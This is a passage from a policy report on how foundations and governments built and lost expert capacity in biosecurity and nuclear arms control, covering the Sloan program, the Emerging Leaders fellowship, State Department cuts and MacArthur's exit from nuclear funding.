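Rejected applicants may also find another fellowship. Sayuri Romei held a MacArthur fellowship at Stanford before her Stanton year at RAND, and Geist has held both as well. Jonathan Pearl, in the first Stanton group, had already been through a CSIS program. Among newer programs, Ploughshares' *Nuclear Futures Fellows* (2026) announces a third class of eight, and in June the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs opened a fellowship in nuclear ethics and security, according to the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Carnegie Council and HFG Launch Nuclear Ethics and Security Fellowship* (2026). A near-miss study of Stanton would therefore measure its advantage over the next available fellowship. That would help the Stanton Foundation decide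 how to use its money, but it would be much less useful for judging whether nuclear fellowships as a whole enlarge the profession. Each program can also count the same person among its successes.

The information for such a study is scattered because Stanton applicants apply to the hosts rather than to the foundation. Each host ranks its own candidates, and someone Harvard turned down may have gone to MIT. A funder could easily fix this when it sets up a program by requiring hosts to keep their rankings and to ask every applicant for permission to contact them ten years later. Collecting the information afterwards is much harder. The Institute of Peace had lost track of dozens of its own fellows within 21 years.

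## Building a biosecurity profession: the Sloan Foundation and the Emerging Leaders program

The Stanton and Scoville fellows entered a nuclear field that already had university centers, journals and employers. In the late 1990s biosecurity had almost none of these. Epidemiologists knew how diseases spread but seldom dealt with the Pentagon, whose specialists in biological weapons thought mainly about protecting troops. According to Gronvall (2012), only a handful of civilian experts worked on biosecurity, and no professional field existed when the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a New York philanthropy, began funding one in 2000.

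D. A. Henderson, who had led the World Health Organization's campaign to eradicate smallpox, told the journalist Tuma that people thought bioterrorism unlikely until 1995. That year the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, and investigators learned that it had also worked on biological weapons. In 1998 Henderson founded a center for civilian biodefense studies at Johns Hopkins University. Its staff brought specialists together to agree on how doctors should respond to anthrax, smallpox, plague and other likely weapons, and published the resulting guidelines in a leading medical journal.

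Doctors needed such guidelines because the victims of a secret attack would feel nothing for days and then go to an ordinary clinic. Chyba, in *Biological Terrorism, Emerging Diseases, and National Security*, made an early case that physicians and health departments would meet an attack before any specialised response team did. (This is the same Christopher Chyba whom Princeton later hired with MacArthur money.)

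Sloan was nearly the only funder, but the Carnegie Corporation of New York was also making grants, including $200,000 to Bradford University in England. Carnegie wanted to strengthen the 1972 convention that bans biological weapons. Governments were then negotiating a way to check compliance with it, but the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Sloan's grantees worked mostly on preparing for an attack, and that work did not depend on a treaty.

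### The money arrived before the experts

In the fall of 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to news organisations and two senators, killing five people. That November, Henderson took charge of a new federal office for public health preparedness. Federal biodefense funding rose by more than 2,000 percent from 2000 to 2010, according to the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation. In 2004, Congress set aside $5.6 billion for Project BioShield, a fund for buying vaccines and drugs against biological weapons. By 2012 the government was spending about that much on civilian biosecurity every year, according to *Biosecurity* (2014), an overview by GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew. Less than 10 percent of that spending went to programs devoted solely to biosecurity.

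Few people knew how to spend such sums. In 2004 the government promised VaxGen, a California company, about $877 million from BioShield for an anthrax vaccine, but it cancelled the contract in 2006 because the company had missed its milestones. The Bush administration's campaign to vaccinate soldiers and emergency workers against smallpox also failed. A book published by ABC-CLIO attributes this to poor communication and public worry about side effects. The campaign failed even though Henderson, a leading expert, held a senior post advising the health department while officials planned it.

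Training more experts in this field also carries a risk. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's biodefense laboratory in Maryland, had sent the 2001 anthrax letters. He killed himself in 2008 as prosecutors prepared charges. A National Academies committee later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. But if the FBI was right, the new laboratories funded by the surge in biodefense spending gave more people the means to do what Ivins did. Sloan's grantees mostly worked on policy and preparedness, which they could study without handling pathogens.

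### Ten years of Sloan grants

Sloan spent $44.1 million on biosecurity between 2000 and 2010, or about $4.4 million a year, some 6 percent of the foundation's giving. Paula Olsiewski, who ran the program, said in GiveWell's *A conversation with Paula Olsiewski on July 19, 2013* (2013) that her staff studied the field, vetted possible grantees and invited proposals from a few of them. Ford had chosen its arms control centers in much the same way. By 2010 Sloan had funded nearly every major organisation in biosecurity.

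The grants covered very different kinds of work. Sloan helped to develop Ready.gov, the federal website that tells households how to prepare for emergencies, and paid for Interpol to train police forces on bioterrorism. It had engineers look for better ways to filter the air in large buildings. It also paid for meetings, and *Prevention of Biothreats* (Gronvall, Bouri and colleagues, 2009) describes one that drew more than 150 officials, congressional staff, scientists and journalists.

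Sloan's clearest influence on policy came through a National Academies committee led by the biologist Gerald Fink. The committee's report described the kinds of experiment that deserve review before they are done, such as making a vaccine ineffective. It also proposed a national advisory board, and the government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity in 2004. The fact that officials carried out a written proposal is good evidence of influence, though the board could only advise. When scientists altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread between ferrets, the board first voted against publishing the work, and journals later published it.

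Olsiewski also gave Sloan some of the credit for the government's guidance on mail-order DNA. Laboratories buy made-to-order DNA from commercial suppliers, and anyone can look up the genetic sequence of smallpox. The guidance, which the health department issued in 2010, asked suppliers to check both the order and the customer, but compliance was voluntary.

The foundation is much less convincing when it links its program to the twentyfold rise in federal spending. Congress increased the funding after the anthrax letters, and would surely have done so without Sloan's grants. The program's more important contribution was a small group of people who were ready with advice when the money came.

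Sloan closed the program on schedule, because it normally funds a subject for about ten years. It then paid Henderson's center, one of its main grantees, to write the program's history. In October 2011 the center's director, Thomas Inglesby, gave Olsiewski an award at the center's conference. Most of the praise for Sloan's work therefore comes from people it had supported. Sloan also left at a bad time. At the same conference Thomas Frieden, director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), said that state and local health departments had lost 44,000 workers in two years. Carnegie and MacArthur had also stopped funding biosecurity. In early 2014 GiveWell knew of only one foundation with a program devoted to it, the Skoll Global Threats Fund, which had spent about $1.5 million in 2011.

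Many of Sloan's grantees carried on regardless. Henderson's center survived because it had another patron.

### The center and its exercises

In 2003 Henderson, Inglesby, Tara O'Toole and about 20 staff left Johns Hopkins for the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC), a hospital company, but kept their offices in Baltimore. Russo's *Biodefense pioneers to start new Pittsburgh center* calls the offer lucrative. Henderson complained in Government Executive's *D.A. Henderson* (2004) that Hopkins had not worked closely enough with Baltimore on a plan that other cities could copy. Ford's endowments had tied its centers to their universities, but this group had no endowment and could move to whichever institution would fund it. The staff credited UPMC's support with making them independent in the Center for Biosecurity of UPMC's *Annual Report 2010-2011* (2011). The group returned to Hopkins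 around the start of 2017 and is now the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

Its best-known products are exercises in which officials act out an epidemic. The organisers release news of the outbreak in stages, so the players must decide what to do before they know how bad it is. In Dark Winter, held in June 2001, former senator Sam Nunn played a president facing a smallpox attack with too little vaccine. In Atlantic Storm in 2005, former senior officials played heads of state who had to decide whether to share their countries' vaccine.

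On its website, the center says Dark Winter was highly influential in the government's decision to buy a national stockpile of smallpox vaccine. But Democracy Now!'s *Bio-Terrorism* (2000) shows that the CDC had already ordered 40 million doses in September 2000, nine months before the exercise. The government later ordered enough for the whole population, but by then the anthrax letters had caused widespread fear. Dark Winter may have affected the size of the later order, but it cannot explain the initial decision to buy vaccine.

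The center has a stronger claim to influence on hospital preparedness. It says the health department based its grant guidance on two of the center's reports. It also takes some credit for the government's 2014 pause in funding experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Its staff argued for restraint, as did many other scientists, but federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox that summer, and those accidents probably did more to bring about the pause than any expert's argument.

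Open Philanthropy reached a similar judgement when it took over as the center's main funder. Its *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017) rates the center's influence on policy as strong around 2000 and less clear afterwards. Open Philanthropy blamed tight funding, waning official interest and the center's reliance on government contracts, which took up its leaders' time and made it harder for them to be candid. It granted the center $16 million over three years, mostly unrestricted, with about $1.5 million a year meant to free staff from projects that the center thought unimportant. The grant was worth $5.3 million a year but raised the annual budget only from $5.3 million to $8 million, so roughly half of it replaced money the center already had.

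Critics have long suspected the field of exaggerating the danger. Democracy Now! headlined its story on the smallpox contract "a Phantom Menace?", and the United States found no active biological weapons program after it invaded Iraq. In a study the center published in 2015, specialists disagreed considerably about the chance of a biological attack. Members of what Peter Haas calls an epistemic community share beliefs about causes, but these specialists did not share an estimate of the risk they were preparing for. They could still work together because a hospital that is ready for an attack is also ready for a natural epidemic, which everyone expects sooner or later.

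### The Emerging Leaders fellowship

By 2012 biosecurity had a research center, a journal and a large federal budget, but few regular ways for newcomers to enter the field. According to the Center for Biosecurity of UPMC (2012), senior officials asked the center to create one. The center chose 25 people from more than 150 applicants for the first class of its Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Initiative.

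Fellows keep their jobs or stay in their degree programs and meet several times over a year. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Class of 2018 Yearbook* (2018) describes one class of 28. In March they spent three days in Washington, where they heard from National Security Council staff and visited the health department. In July they joined former fellows for two days to present research. In September they spent four days in Oxford, where they toured a company that makes DNA sequencers and finished with an exercise about a viral outbreak. Six current and former fellows then won places on a trip to Geneva for the annual meeting on the biological weapons convention.

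The class included a veterinarian, a lawyer at the CDC, Army officers, university virologists and the planning and preparedness manager of a healthcare coalition in Washington State. People in these jobs rarely meet through work. Many already knew one part of the subject well, and in the fellowship they mainly learned about the other parts and met the people in charge. The steering committee had members from the White House, the Pentagon, the CDC and the British defence staff.

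The fellowship has become harder to get into. About one applicant in six got into the first class. For 2024 the center accepted 30 of about 350 applicants, or about one in twelve, according to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Center for Health Security announces fellows accepted to Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity* (2023). For 2026 it accepted 25 of more than 270.

The Defense Department paid for the Emerging Leaders program's first five years, then declined to renew for reasons unrelated to the program's quality. Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* records a replacement grant of $2,744,000 for three years. With about 28 fellows a year, that is roughly $33,000 for each of 84 places. The 2018 class had nine days of workshops, which works out to about $3,600 per fellow per day, although the grant also covered staff and events for former fellows.

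This is expensive for a series of meetings but cheap for a fellowship, because the fellows' employers keep paying their salaries. RAND's postdoctoral stipend is more than three times as much, and a Stanton-style program that adds one specialist for every ten fellows spends $1.1 million per added specialist. The Emerging Leaders program would match that cost if it changed the career of one fellow in 34. Nine days of workshops are less likely to change a career than a year of paid research, but they can be worth the money even if they do so much less often.

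The foundation gave three reasons for the grant: the field had too few people, its specialists worked apart from one another, and government needed better-informed staff. It relied partly on the opinion of its own biosecurity officer, Jaime Yassif, a fellow in the first class who later joined the steering committee. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, a fellow in 2018, now runs the fund that pays for the program. The group of people involved is as small as the one around Ford's centers, and nobody outside it seems to have published an evaluation.

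### What the fellows went on to do

The program has more than 330 former fellows, and some have held important posts. Renee Wegrzyn, from the first class, became the first director of the government's new agency for high-risk health research in 2022. Michelle Rozo and Alexander Titus, both from the class of 2018, became members of a congressional commission on biotechnology. Two of the commission's staff have since been fellows.

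The fellowship can rarely be credited with what its fellows go on to do, because it selects people whose careers are already going well. Rozo was working in a senator's office on the renewal of the main pandemic preparedness law when she became a fellow. Neil Vora, from the same class, directed New York City's contact tracing during the COVID-19 pandemic, but the CDC had posted him to the city's health department years before. The case for the fellowship's influence is slightly stronger for Caitlin Rivers, from the class of 2015, who had joined the center's staff by 2018 and helped start the CDC's outbreak forecasting center in 2021. The fellowship may have led her to join the staff, though she was already an epidemiologist.

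COVID-19 also showed how little expertise can do when leaders do not use it. In October 2019 the center ran an exercise about a new coronavirus and helped publish an index that ranked the United States first in the world for preparedness. The country then suffered one of the highest death tolls in the pandemic. The index mostly measured laboratories, plans and laws, and gave little information about whether a president would follow the plans or the public would trust them.

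The center could learn more about its fellowship than most programs can. It picks every fellow from a single pool of applicants, whereas Stanton's hosts each keep their own list. If it can trace a similar number of applicants who just missed a place, it also has enough former fellows to detect a difference of about ten percentage points between the shares of the two groups who stay in the field.

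### From biology to AI

None of the 28 biographies in the 2018 yearbook mentions work on AI policy. The class of 2024 included an employee of The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Center for Health Security announces fellows accepted to Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity* (2025) lists Luca Righetti of GovAI, which researches AI governance, and Jasper Götting of SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks.

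AI companies and governments had begun to ask whether a chatbot could help someone make a weapon from a pathogen. A virologist can tell whether a model's advice would work in a laboratory, which a programmer can't easily do. RAND found in early 2024 that the chatbots of the time did not measurably improve teams' plans for a biological attack. A year later, Götting and colleagues published a test of practical virology questions that researchers usually learn to answer in the laboratory. OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 percent of the expert virologists who took it.

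Concern about AI also revived one of Sloan's old projects, the screening of DNA orders, and drew a president's attention to the compulsory screening that biosecurity specialists had advocated for years. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI directed the White House science office to write a screening framework. Under the resulting rules, federally funded researchers were to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders, which the 2010 guidance had never required. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline.

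Biosecurity also shares a major funder with AI safety, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. According to Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness*, it has made more than 140 biosecurity grants worth over $260 million, about six times what Sloan spent. The Center for Health Security alone has received at least $48 million, including $19.5 million in 2019 (Good Ventures, *CHS*). The field would be in serious trouble if this foundation left as Sloan did. Carnegie has returned, however, with a grant to the Brown University Pandemic Center (2026) to train African specialists in subjects that include AI-assisted biotechnology. An earlier class there worked on safeguards for made-to-order DNA, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Building a Bench of Biosecurity Leaders* (2025).

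Government jobs have become less secure. In 2025 the Trump administration dismissed Wegrzyn, cut about 10,000 posts from the health department and cancelled nearly $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines. Gerald Parker, who headed the White House biosecurity office, resigned that July. Six of the 28 fellows in 2018 worked for American agencies or the armed forces, and four of the 25 chosen for 2026 work for American agencies. Another four work for the British government or the European Commission, which had nobody in the 2018 class.

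## The loss of nuclear expertise after the Cold War and attempts to renew it

Nuclear arms control was already more than 50 years old when the American government dismissed biosecurity specialists in 2025, while biosecurity had been a profession for only about 25. Arms control had been losing people since the 1990s. The government closed or merged the offices where its negotiators worked, and most of the foundations that had funded outside experts stopped doing so.

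### The end of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency

The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency was small, but its director could take an argument directly to the president. James Goodby, who worked there during the test ban talks of 1961 to 1963, considers this access one reason the agency could play a unique role. Thomas Graham, its longtime general counsel, gave the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee an example in 2008. He said that for a long time the agency alone had argued for extending the pause in American nuclear tests. President Clinton extended the pause in 1993.

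After the Cold War, Republicans in Congress forced the Clinton administration to shrink the agency and fold it into the State Department, according to the Arms Control Association's *Who Will Lead the Effort to Reduce the Nuclear Threat?* (2025). The merger took effect in April 1999. John Holum, the agency's last director, describes negotiating it in *Revisiting Arms Control Organization, Again*. He wanted the government's top arms control official to keep a direct line to the president, and he wanted to protect the technical staff's jobs. He raised the first point with Secretary of State Madeleine Albright in a car on the way to a White House meeting, where the two took opposite sides. On the way back she said this had worked well and accepted his plan.

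By 2013 Holum had concluded that both protections were gone. When the Bush administration negotiated nuclear cooperation with India from 2005 to 2007, the State Department's nonproliferation experts objected that the deal would weaken the nonproliferation treaty, which India had refused to sign. They lost the argument inside the department and had no way to take it further. Holum admits the deal would almost certainly have gone through anyway. He thinks experts with more influence might have won better terms, such as an Indian promise to give up its weapons eventually, though India seems very unlikely to have agreed to that.

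The technical staff left more gradually. The State Department promotes diplomats who change posts every few years, and by Holum's account its managers expected scientists to draft talking points for them. Many of the agency's experts retired or quit in frustration, and the department was slow to replace them. Holum drew on a 2013 study by Leon Ratz for Harvard's Belfer Center, which the Ford Foundation had funded in 1973 because arms control needed a new generation of experts.

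In *The Vanishing Infrastructure of Arms Control* (Arms Control Association, December 2026), Ian Fleming Zhou argues that the government has lost its capacity to prepare for negotiations, its trained people, its working routines and its professional relationships, as well as an agency. There is good evidence for each loss. Holum's team had fought for seats at the lower-level meetings where policy first takes shape, and those seats depended on the direct line that disappeared. Holum also doubted that anyone could rebuild the general counsel's office, which had kept a full record of past negotiations and knew the exact terms of each treaty.

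*The Bureau of Arms Control* (2004), a State Department Office of Inspector General review of the three bureaus that had replaced the agency, gives an example of the damage to relationships. At a 2004 meeting to prepare the next review of the nonproliferation treaty, five senior American officials spoke, and foreign delegations had to guess whose position counted.

### Warnings about the weapons workforce

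Congress paid more attention to the people who build nuclear weapons than to arms control experts. In March 1999, a month before the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency closed, a commission led by retired admiral Henry Chiles warned that the weapons laboratories and factories would soon lose many of their most experienced people to retirement. The United States had stopped testing in 1992, so their successors would have to learn the work without testing their own designs. In 2008 Chiles led a second study, for a Pentagon advisory board, that raised much the same concern.

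These warnings matter for arms control too, because the laboratories employ many of the people who know how to identify a warhead or detect a test. But most of the jobs are in weapons work. The Congressional Budget Office expects American nuclear forces to cost $946 billion through 2034. In its 2026 budget request, the Trump administration asked for more money for warheads and less for nonproliferation, which may draw young physicists toward weapons work.

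The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that even the weapons agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration, had lost more people than it gained in its recent hiring drive (reported in Newhouse 2026, *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions*). Contractors run the laboratories, so the losses are mainly among the federal employees who supervise them.

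### The dismissals of 2025 and the end of New START

In April 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that he would merge the department's arms control and nonproliferation bureaus under one assistant secretary. The department had already reorganised these offices four times since the late 1990s, according to *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices* (Kimball, 2025). Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, reported that officials feared the department would lose specialised knowledge through staff cuts and retirements.

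The State Department made the cuts on 11 July. It fired more than 1,300 employees (Lee, 2025, *Days after Supreme Court go-ahead, State Department fires over 1,300 employees*), of whom about 1,100 were civil servants and nearly 250 were foreign service officers, according to The Dispatch. These figures cover the whole department, and it is unclear how many of those fired worked on weapons. But if Holum is right that the technical experts were mostly civil servants, most of the cuts fell on the group that included them.

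The Steady State (2025), a group of former national security officials, complained that nobody with experience remained to guide American work in the Conference on Disarmament and the United Nations disarmament bodies. The group opposes the administration, but people who lost their jobs support its general point. One of them, who wrote in The Foreign Service Journal (2025), had advised the department on chemical and biological weapons and managed nonproliferation programs worth more than $50 million.

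A year later, Democrats in Congress proposed letting dismissed foreign service officers return without retaking the entrance exam, as Newhouse (2026) reports in *A year after State layoffs, ex-feds say U.S. is paying the price*. The proposal would not help the civil servants, who made up four-fifths of those dismissed.

New START's expiry in February 2026 ended a different kind of training, on-site inspection. The treaty allowed the United States and Russia up to 18 inspections a year at each other's bases, where teams counted the warheads on individual missiles. Like the inspectors in Iraq, they learned mainly by working alongside experienced colleagues. The two governments stopped the inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them, so neither side's inspectors had practised for almost six years when the treaty expired. In *Life After New START*, Mike Albertson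 (2025) had advised specialists a year before the expiry to accept that none of the treaty's provisions was likely to survive.

Inspectors still get some practice through the test-ban treaty. The organisation preparing to enforce it has held a major field exercise in Namibia, according to the December 2026 issue of the Arms Control Association's journal. But this kind of exercise does not teach inspectors how to count warheads at a Russian missile base.

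### Foundations leave

Private funders had begun to leave long before this. The Ford Foundation turned to other interests after McGeorge Bundy left, and its later staff did not even hold Cornell to its unpaid pledge. The W. Alton Jones Foundation, which had helped pay for the Washington dinners where scholars met senators, dissolved itself in 2001.

The Hewlett Foundation's Nuclear Security Initiative spent about $25 million between 2008 and 2014 and closed on schedule. Time-limited funding can work well for a campaign. The Senate approved New START during those years, and Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, recalls that vote as the only time in her 15 years in the field that anyone hired a public relations firm to help nuclear experts make their case. But such funding is less suited to training experts, because seven years is barely long enough to finish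 a doctorate and find a first job.

That left the Carnegie Corporation and MacArthur as the two large funders. MacArthur had given the field about $460 million over three decades, and Carnegie has given about $180 million since 1983, though the two foundations may not have counted the same kinds of grants.

### MacArthur's Big Bet

In December 2015 the MacArthur Foundation's board approved a program it called a Big Bet, to end the production of highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the materials needed for nuclear weapons, and eliminate existing stocks. The staff expected the nonproliferation treaty and the agreements around it to be more stable by 2025, and governments to negotiate an agreement on the materials by 2030. Between October 2014 and June 2020 the foundation made 228 grants worth $100.8 million to 88 organisations, an average of about $200,000 a year for each.

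Donald Trump's election in 2016 upset the plan because his administration doubted the value of the agreements that MacArthur wanted to build on. In 2017 MacArthur's board put more money into protecting those agreements. But it kept the same methods and expected the same results, according to *Nuclear Challenges* (Gienapp, Chew and colleagues, 2020), an evaluation that MacArthur commissioned from the consulting firm ORS Impact.

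The evaluators gathered evidence from May 2019 to June 2020 through interviews, surveys, grant reports and an analysis of how members of Congress talked about nuclear policy. They found that grantees' proposals had reached senior congressional staff and that grantees had kept talks going between rival countries. They also credited grantees with contributing to several policy decisions, including the closure of an American plant for turning plutonium into reactor fuel and the funding of research on submarine reactors that do not need weapons-grade uranium.

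Still, the evaluators saw no "clear line of sight" from these results to the goals for 2025 and 2030. In its summary of their work, the MacArthur Foundation said the system of nuclear agreements was considerably weaker in 2020 than in 2015, partly because of the Trump administration. After a review late in 2020, the board decided to end the program early, and the foundation announced its departure in 2021.

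The evaluators answered the question MacArthur had asked, but that question was a poor test of the grantees. No group of think tanks could make nine nuclear-armed governments give up their plutonium in 15 years, even with $100 million. The evaluators warned that their findings were not a judgement on the grantees or the field. Carnegie had spent eight years on seminars and dinners before the Soviet Union began to collapse and the contacts it had made became useful. If its board had set a target for 1988 and measured progress towards it, the board might well have closed the program before it produced any results.

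### The closing program

MacArthur spent about $30 million more over three years to ease its exit, and closed the program in 2024. Nearly $26 million of this went into four parts. Evaluators rated the progress of each part on a scale of none, some, mixed and good.

| Part | What it paid for | Money | Grantees | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultivate | Bringing new people and organisations into the field | $5.5 million | 13 | Mixed |
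| Innovate | New thinking on nuclear deterrence | $4.3 million | 5 | Some |
| Lead | Reducing the security risks of more nuclear power | $3.1 million | 5 | Some |
| Preserve | Core support for established organisations | $12.8 million | 10 | Good |

The ratings come from the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024). Between December 2022 and July 2024, the evaluators held 32 interviews with grantees and 30 with outside experts and funders, speaking to 68 people in all. They also read grant reports and counted publications and events. They had no comparison group. Because they finished the interviews before the program ended, they could record what grantees feared would happen without MacArthur, but not what happened afterward.

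Nearly half of the ten organisations that received core support, probably four, found replacement money, and the evaluators counted any amount. Most of the ten, including some that had found new funders, worried that they could not go on working as before, so the rating of "good progress" seems generous. It reflects that all ten had at least started looking for money.

The evaluators' most worrying finding for the profession's future came from a few grantees. They said that women and people of color who had recently entered the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. This evidence is thin, since it rests on impressions and the evaluators did not count departures. But one would expect this pattern when money runs short, because a junior researcher on a one-year grant cannot wait for better times the way a senior scholar with an endowed post can.

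Drawing on their experience of the exit, MacArthur's staff advised other funders to make a concrete exit plan at the start, tell grantees clearly what is coming, and coordinate with the foundations that remain. The first piece of advice would have been hard for MacArthur to follow, because it had meant to stay longer.

### How large the gap was

Estimates of MacArthur's share of private nuclear funding range from about 30 to 45 percent. Toma, who had worked at an association of peace and security donors, used its database to estimate that private funders gave about $47 million a year, of which MacArthur gave about $15 million, or 32 percent. MacArthur's own total for the Big Bet averages about $17.5 million a year, or 37 percent of Toma's figure for all private funders. A 45 percent share would require MacArthur to have given $21 million a year, or total private funding to have been only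 about $33 million. Either is possible if someone picks a peak year or excludes grants that deal only partly with nuclear weapons. The best estimate for the whole period is a little over a third.

Toma expected the gap after 2023 to be about $5 million a year, compared with MacArthur's $15 million. She assumed that Longview Philanthropy, a newer organisation that advises wealthy donors, would give around $10 million a year through a program that Carl Robichaud, formerly of Carnegie, had come to help run. If Longview gave only half of that, the gap would double.

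She predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain" even though the field was losing only about a tenth of its money. She argued that the kind of money mattered more than the amount. MacArthur gave large, flexible grants over several years, and it supported some organisations that had few other major donors. Those organisations could still close even if a new funder replaced most of the dollars.

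### New money, mostly for projects

Carnegie Corporation of New York, now the largest private funder of nuclear policy work, tried to bring in other funders. In April 2025 it announced a consortium with Longview, Founders Pledge, PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor, with up to $10.2 million to start. Carnegie's share is up to $4 million over two years (*New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced by Carnegie Corporation*, 2025).

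The consortium's first call offered between $50,000 and $750,000 over two years for specific projects, according to *Information Sessions* (2025), a notice from ASEEES, an association of scholars of Eastern Europe and Eurasia. It drew nearly 500 applications. The funders chose 12, about one in forty, and gave them $5.44 million in total, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). If each application took a week to write, the applicants together spent nearly ten years of work on them.

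The winners included MIT, which will study whether inspectors could check for nuclear weapons in orbit, and a London verification group that will estimate China's stocks of weapons material from public sources. Most of the winners were established institutions. The average grant is about $227,000 a year, slightly more than the average MacArthur grantee received under the Big Bet, but MacArthur supported seven times as many organisations.

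Some of this money was counted in two announcements. On the same day, Carnegie published a separate list of $8.2 million in grants to 20 organisations, and eight of those grants, worth almost $3 million, were its contributions to the consortium's projects. Carnegie therefore supplied more than half of the first round. The other members together supplied about $2.5 million, much less than MacArthur used to give in a year, although they also make grants of their own.

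Carnegie Corporation of New York's remaining grants did more for training. *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded by Carnegie Corporation* (2026) lists $320,000 for the Scoville fellowships, $300,000 for Dartmouth College to teach young scholars how to model the effects of nuclear weapons, and $400,000 for a program that teaches nuclear policy specialists and AI specialists about each other's fields. The largest, $800,000, went to Princeton for research and training.

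The largest funding for training new experts now comes from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), through its two university consortia. Nuclear News' *NNSA grants nonproliferation-related funds to two university consortia* (2024) notes that one purpose of the funding is to develop the workforce of the Energy Department's laboratories. The NNSA's program with CSIS for future negotiators is far smaller. The government is therefore training people to detect nuclear tests and hidden stockpiles faster than it is training people to negotiate about them.

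### The case for a smaller field

Some of this decline was reasonable because the Soviet Union was gone, and the United States and Russia had dismantled most of their warheads. By the early 1990s the agency's own position had also weakened. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, explains in *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* that arms control expertise had spread through the executive branch. The agency kept an advantage in only a few areas, such as nonproliferation and chemical disarmament.

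In 2004, the inspector general's staff described the arms control bureau as "largely in search of work", with some employees embarrassed by how little they had to do. The three bureaus employed about 350 people, and staff generally agreed that they had enough money. Holum blames the lack of work on John Bolton, the under secretary at the time, who disliked formal arms control and neglected the offices responsible for it. An Arms Control Association article called the bureau's complaint of idleness puzzling, because the Bush administration had signed a new treaty with Russia and was working on several other agreements.

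Both explanations are probably right, but neither supports getting rid of the experts. The inspectors found the nonproliferation bureau overworked while the arms control bureau had too little to do. They recommended merging the two to use people and money more efficiently, and expected the merger to require no additional staff and probably produce some savings. They also praised the bureaus' cooperation when Libya gave up its weapons programs in December 2003, a decision few officials had expected. Ten years later, the United States and Russia agreed to remove Syria's chemical weapons, and Holum pointed out how much harder this would have been without people who already knew the procedures.

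Nuclear danger can rise within a few months, but a verification specialist takes ten years or more to train. A government that staffs only for the current level of danger will therefore be short of people whenever the danger increases. This risk was modest in 1999 but much larger in 2025, when New START was about to expire and China's arsenal was growing.

A different criticism is that the field had become closed and stale. MacArthur's evaluators found that the same people had led it for decades and that newcomers struggled to get established. Toma thought some funders kept favourite organisations on "philanthropic life-support" when they ought to close. Christopher Ford, an assistant secretary of state in the first Trump administration, argues in the New Paradigms Forum's *The Politics of Arms Control* that parts of the community still worked from assumptions of the 1990s, when rivalry between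 great powers seemed over. Joseph Cirincione, a veteran advocate of disarmament, writes from the opposite side of the argument in *Can We Prevent Nuclear Catastrophe during the Trump Administration?* He tells his colleagues to face "our collective failure" because he sees no meaningful reduction in nuclear danger since the 2015 agreement with Iran.

Cirincione is too hard on the experts, since they could not make a president want a treaty. But the criticism that the field is closed is fair, and the funding cuts have probably made the problem worse. MacArthur put half of its closing grants into ten established organisations and about a fifth into bringing in new people. The consortium attracted hundreds of outsiders with its open call but turned almost all of them away for lack of money.

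Governments may soon need these experts again. The Arms Control Association's December 2026 journal reports that China, Russia and the United States are to discuss reducing nuclear risks. If those talks lead to negotiations, the State Department will have to staff them with people it kept in July 2025 and those it can persuade to return.

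## Which mechanisms lasted and which gained influence

Whether the State Department can find experienced people for new talks depends partly on what agencies and foundations paid for decades ago. Such spending is durable if the people it trained and their institutions are still at work many years after the first grant, and influential if the experts' work changes a decision. Several of the eight cases met only one of these standards.

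| Case | Who paid | What the money bought | How long | People | Policy it touched | When the money stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University arms control centers | Ford | Fellowships, courses, a journal, endowments | Grants from 1973, endowments from 1977 | Over 400 Harvard fellows in 25 years | Perhaps Carter's nuclear power policy | Endowed centers stayed open |
| Work behind Nunn-Lugar | Carnegie, MacArthur, W. Alton Jones | Studies, dinners, seminars with legislators | 1983 into the 1990s | A small group at a few institutions | The 1991 act | Pentagon paid for the program itself |
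| Test-ban seismology | Defense Department, later Energy Department | Instruments, stations, university research | Since 1959, with deep cuts | No count; several departments grew | American inspection demands in 1962; the 150-kiloton dispute | Stations decayed; seismologists studied earthquakes |
| Soviet exchanges | Cyrus Eaton, Ford, NRDC and others | Conferences, private talks, three seismic stations | From 1957, with gaps | About 430 at Pugwash by 1967 | Perhaps the ABM Treaty; the 1986 House vote on testing | Study Group had no successor for five years |
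| Chinese exchanges | American foundations, both governments | Talks, fellowships, laboratory projects | From 1988, with gaps | About 100 at the weapons academy by 2004 | Perhaps China's 1996 test-ban signature | Politics, not money, ended the weapons laboratories' contacts |
| Nuclear fellowships | MacArthur, Carnegie, Stanton, the government | Research time, retraining, first jobs, contacts | Since the 1980s | 226 Scoville fellows; 12 to 18 Stanton fellows in the years with figures | None that anyone has traced | Some programs closed, others opened |
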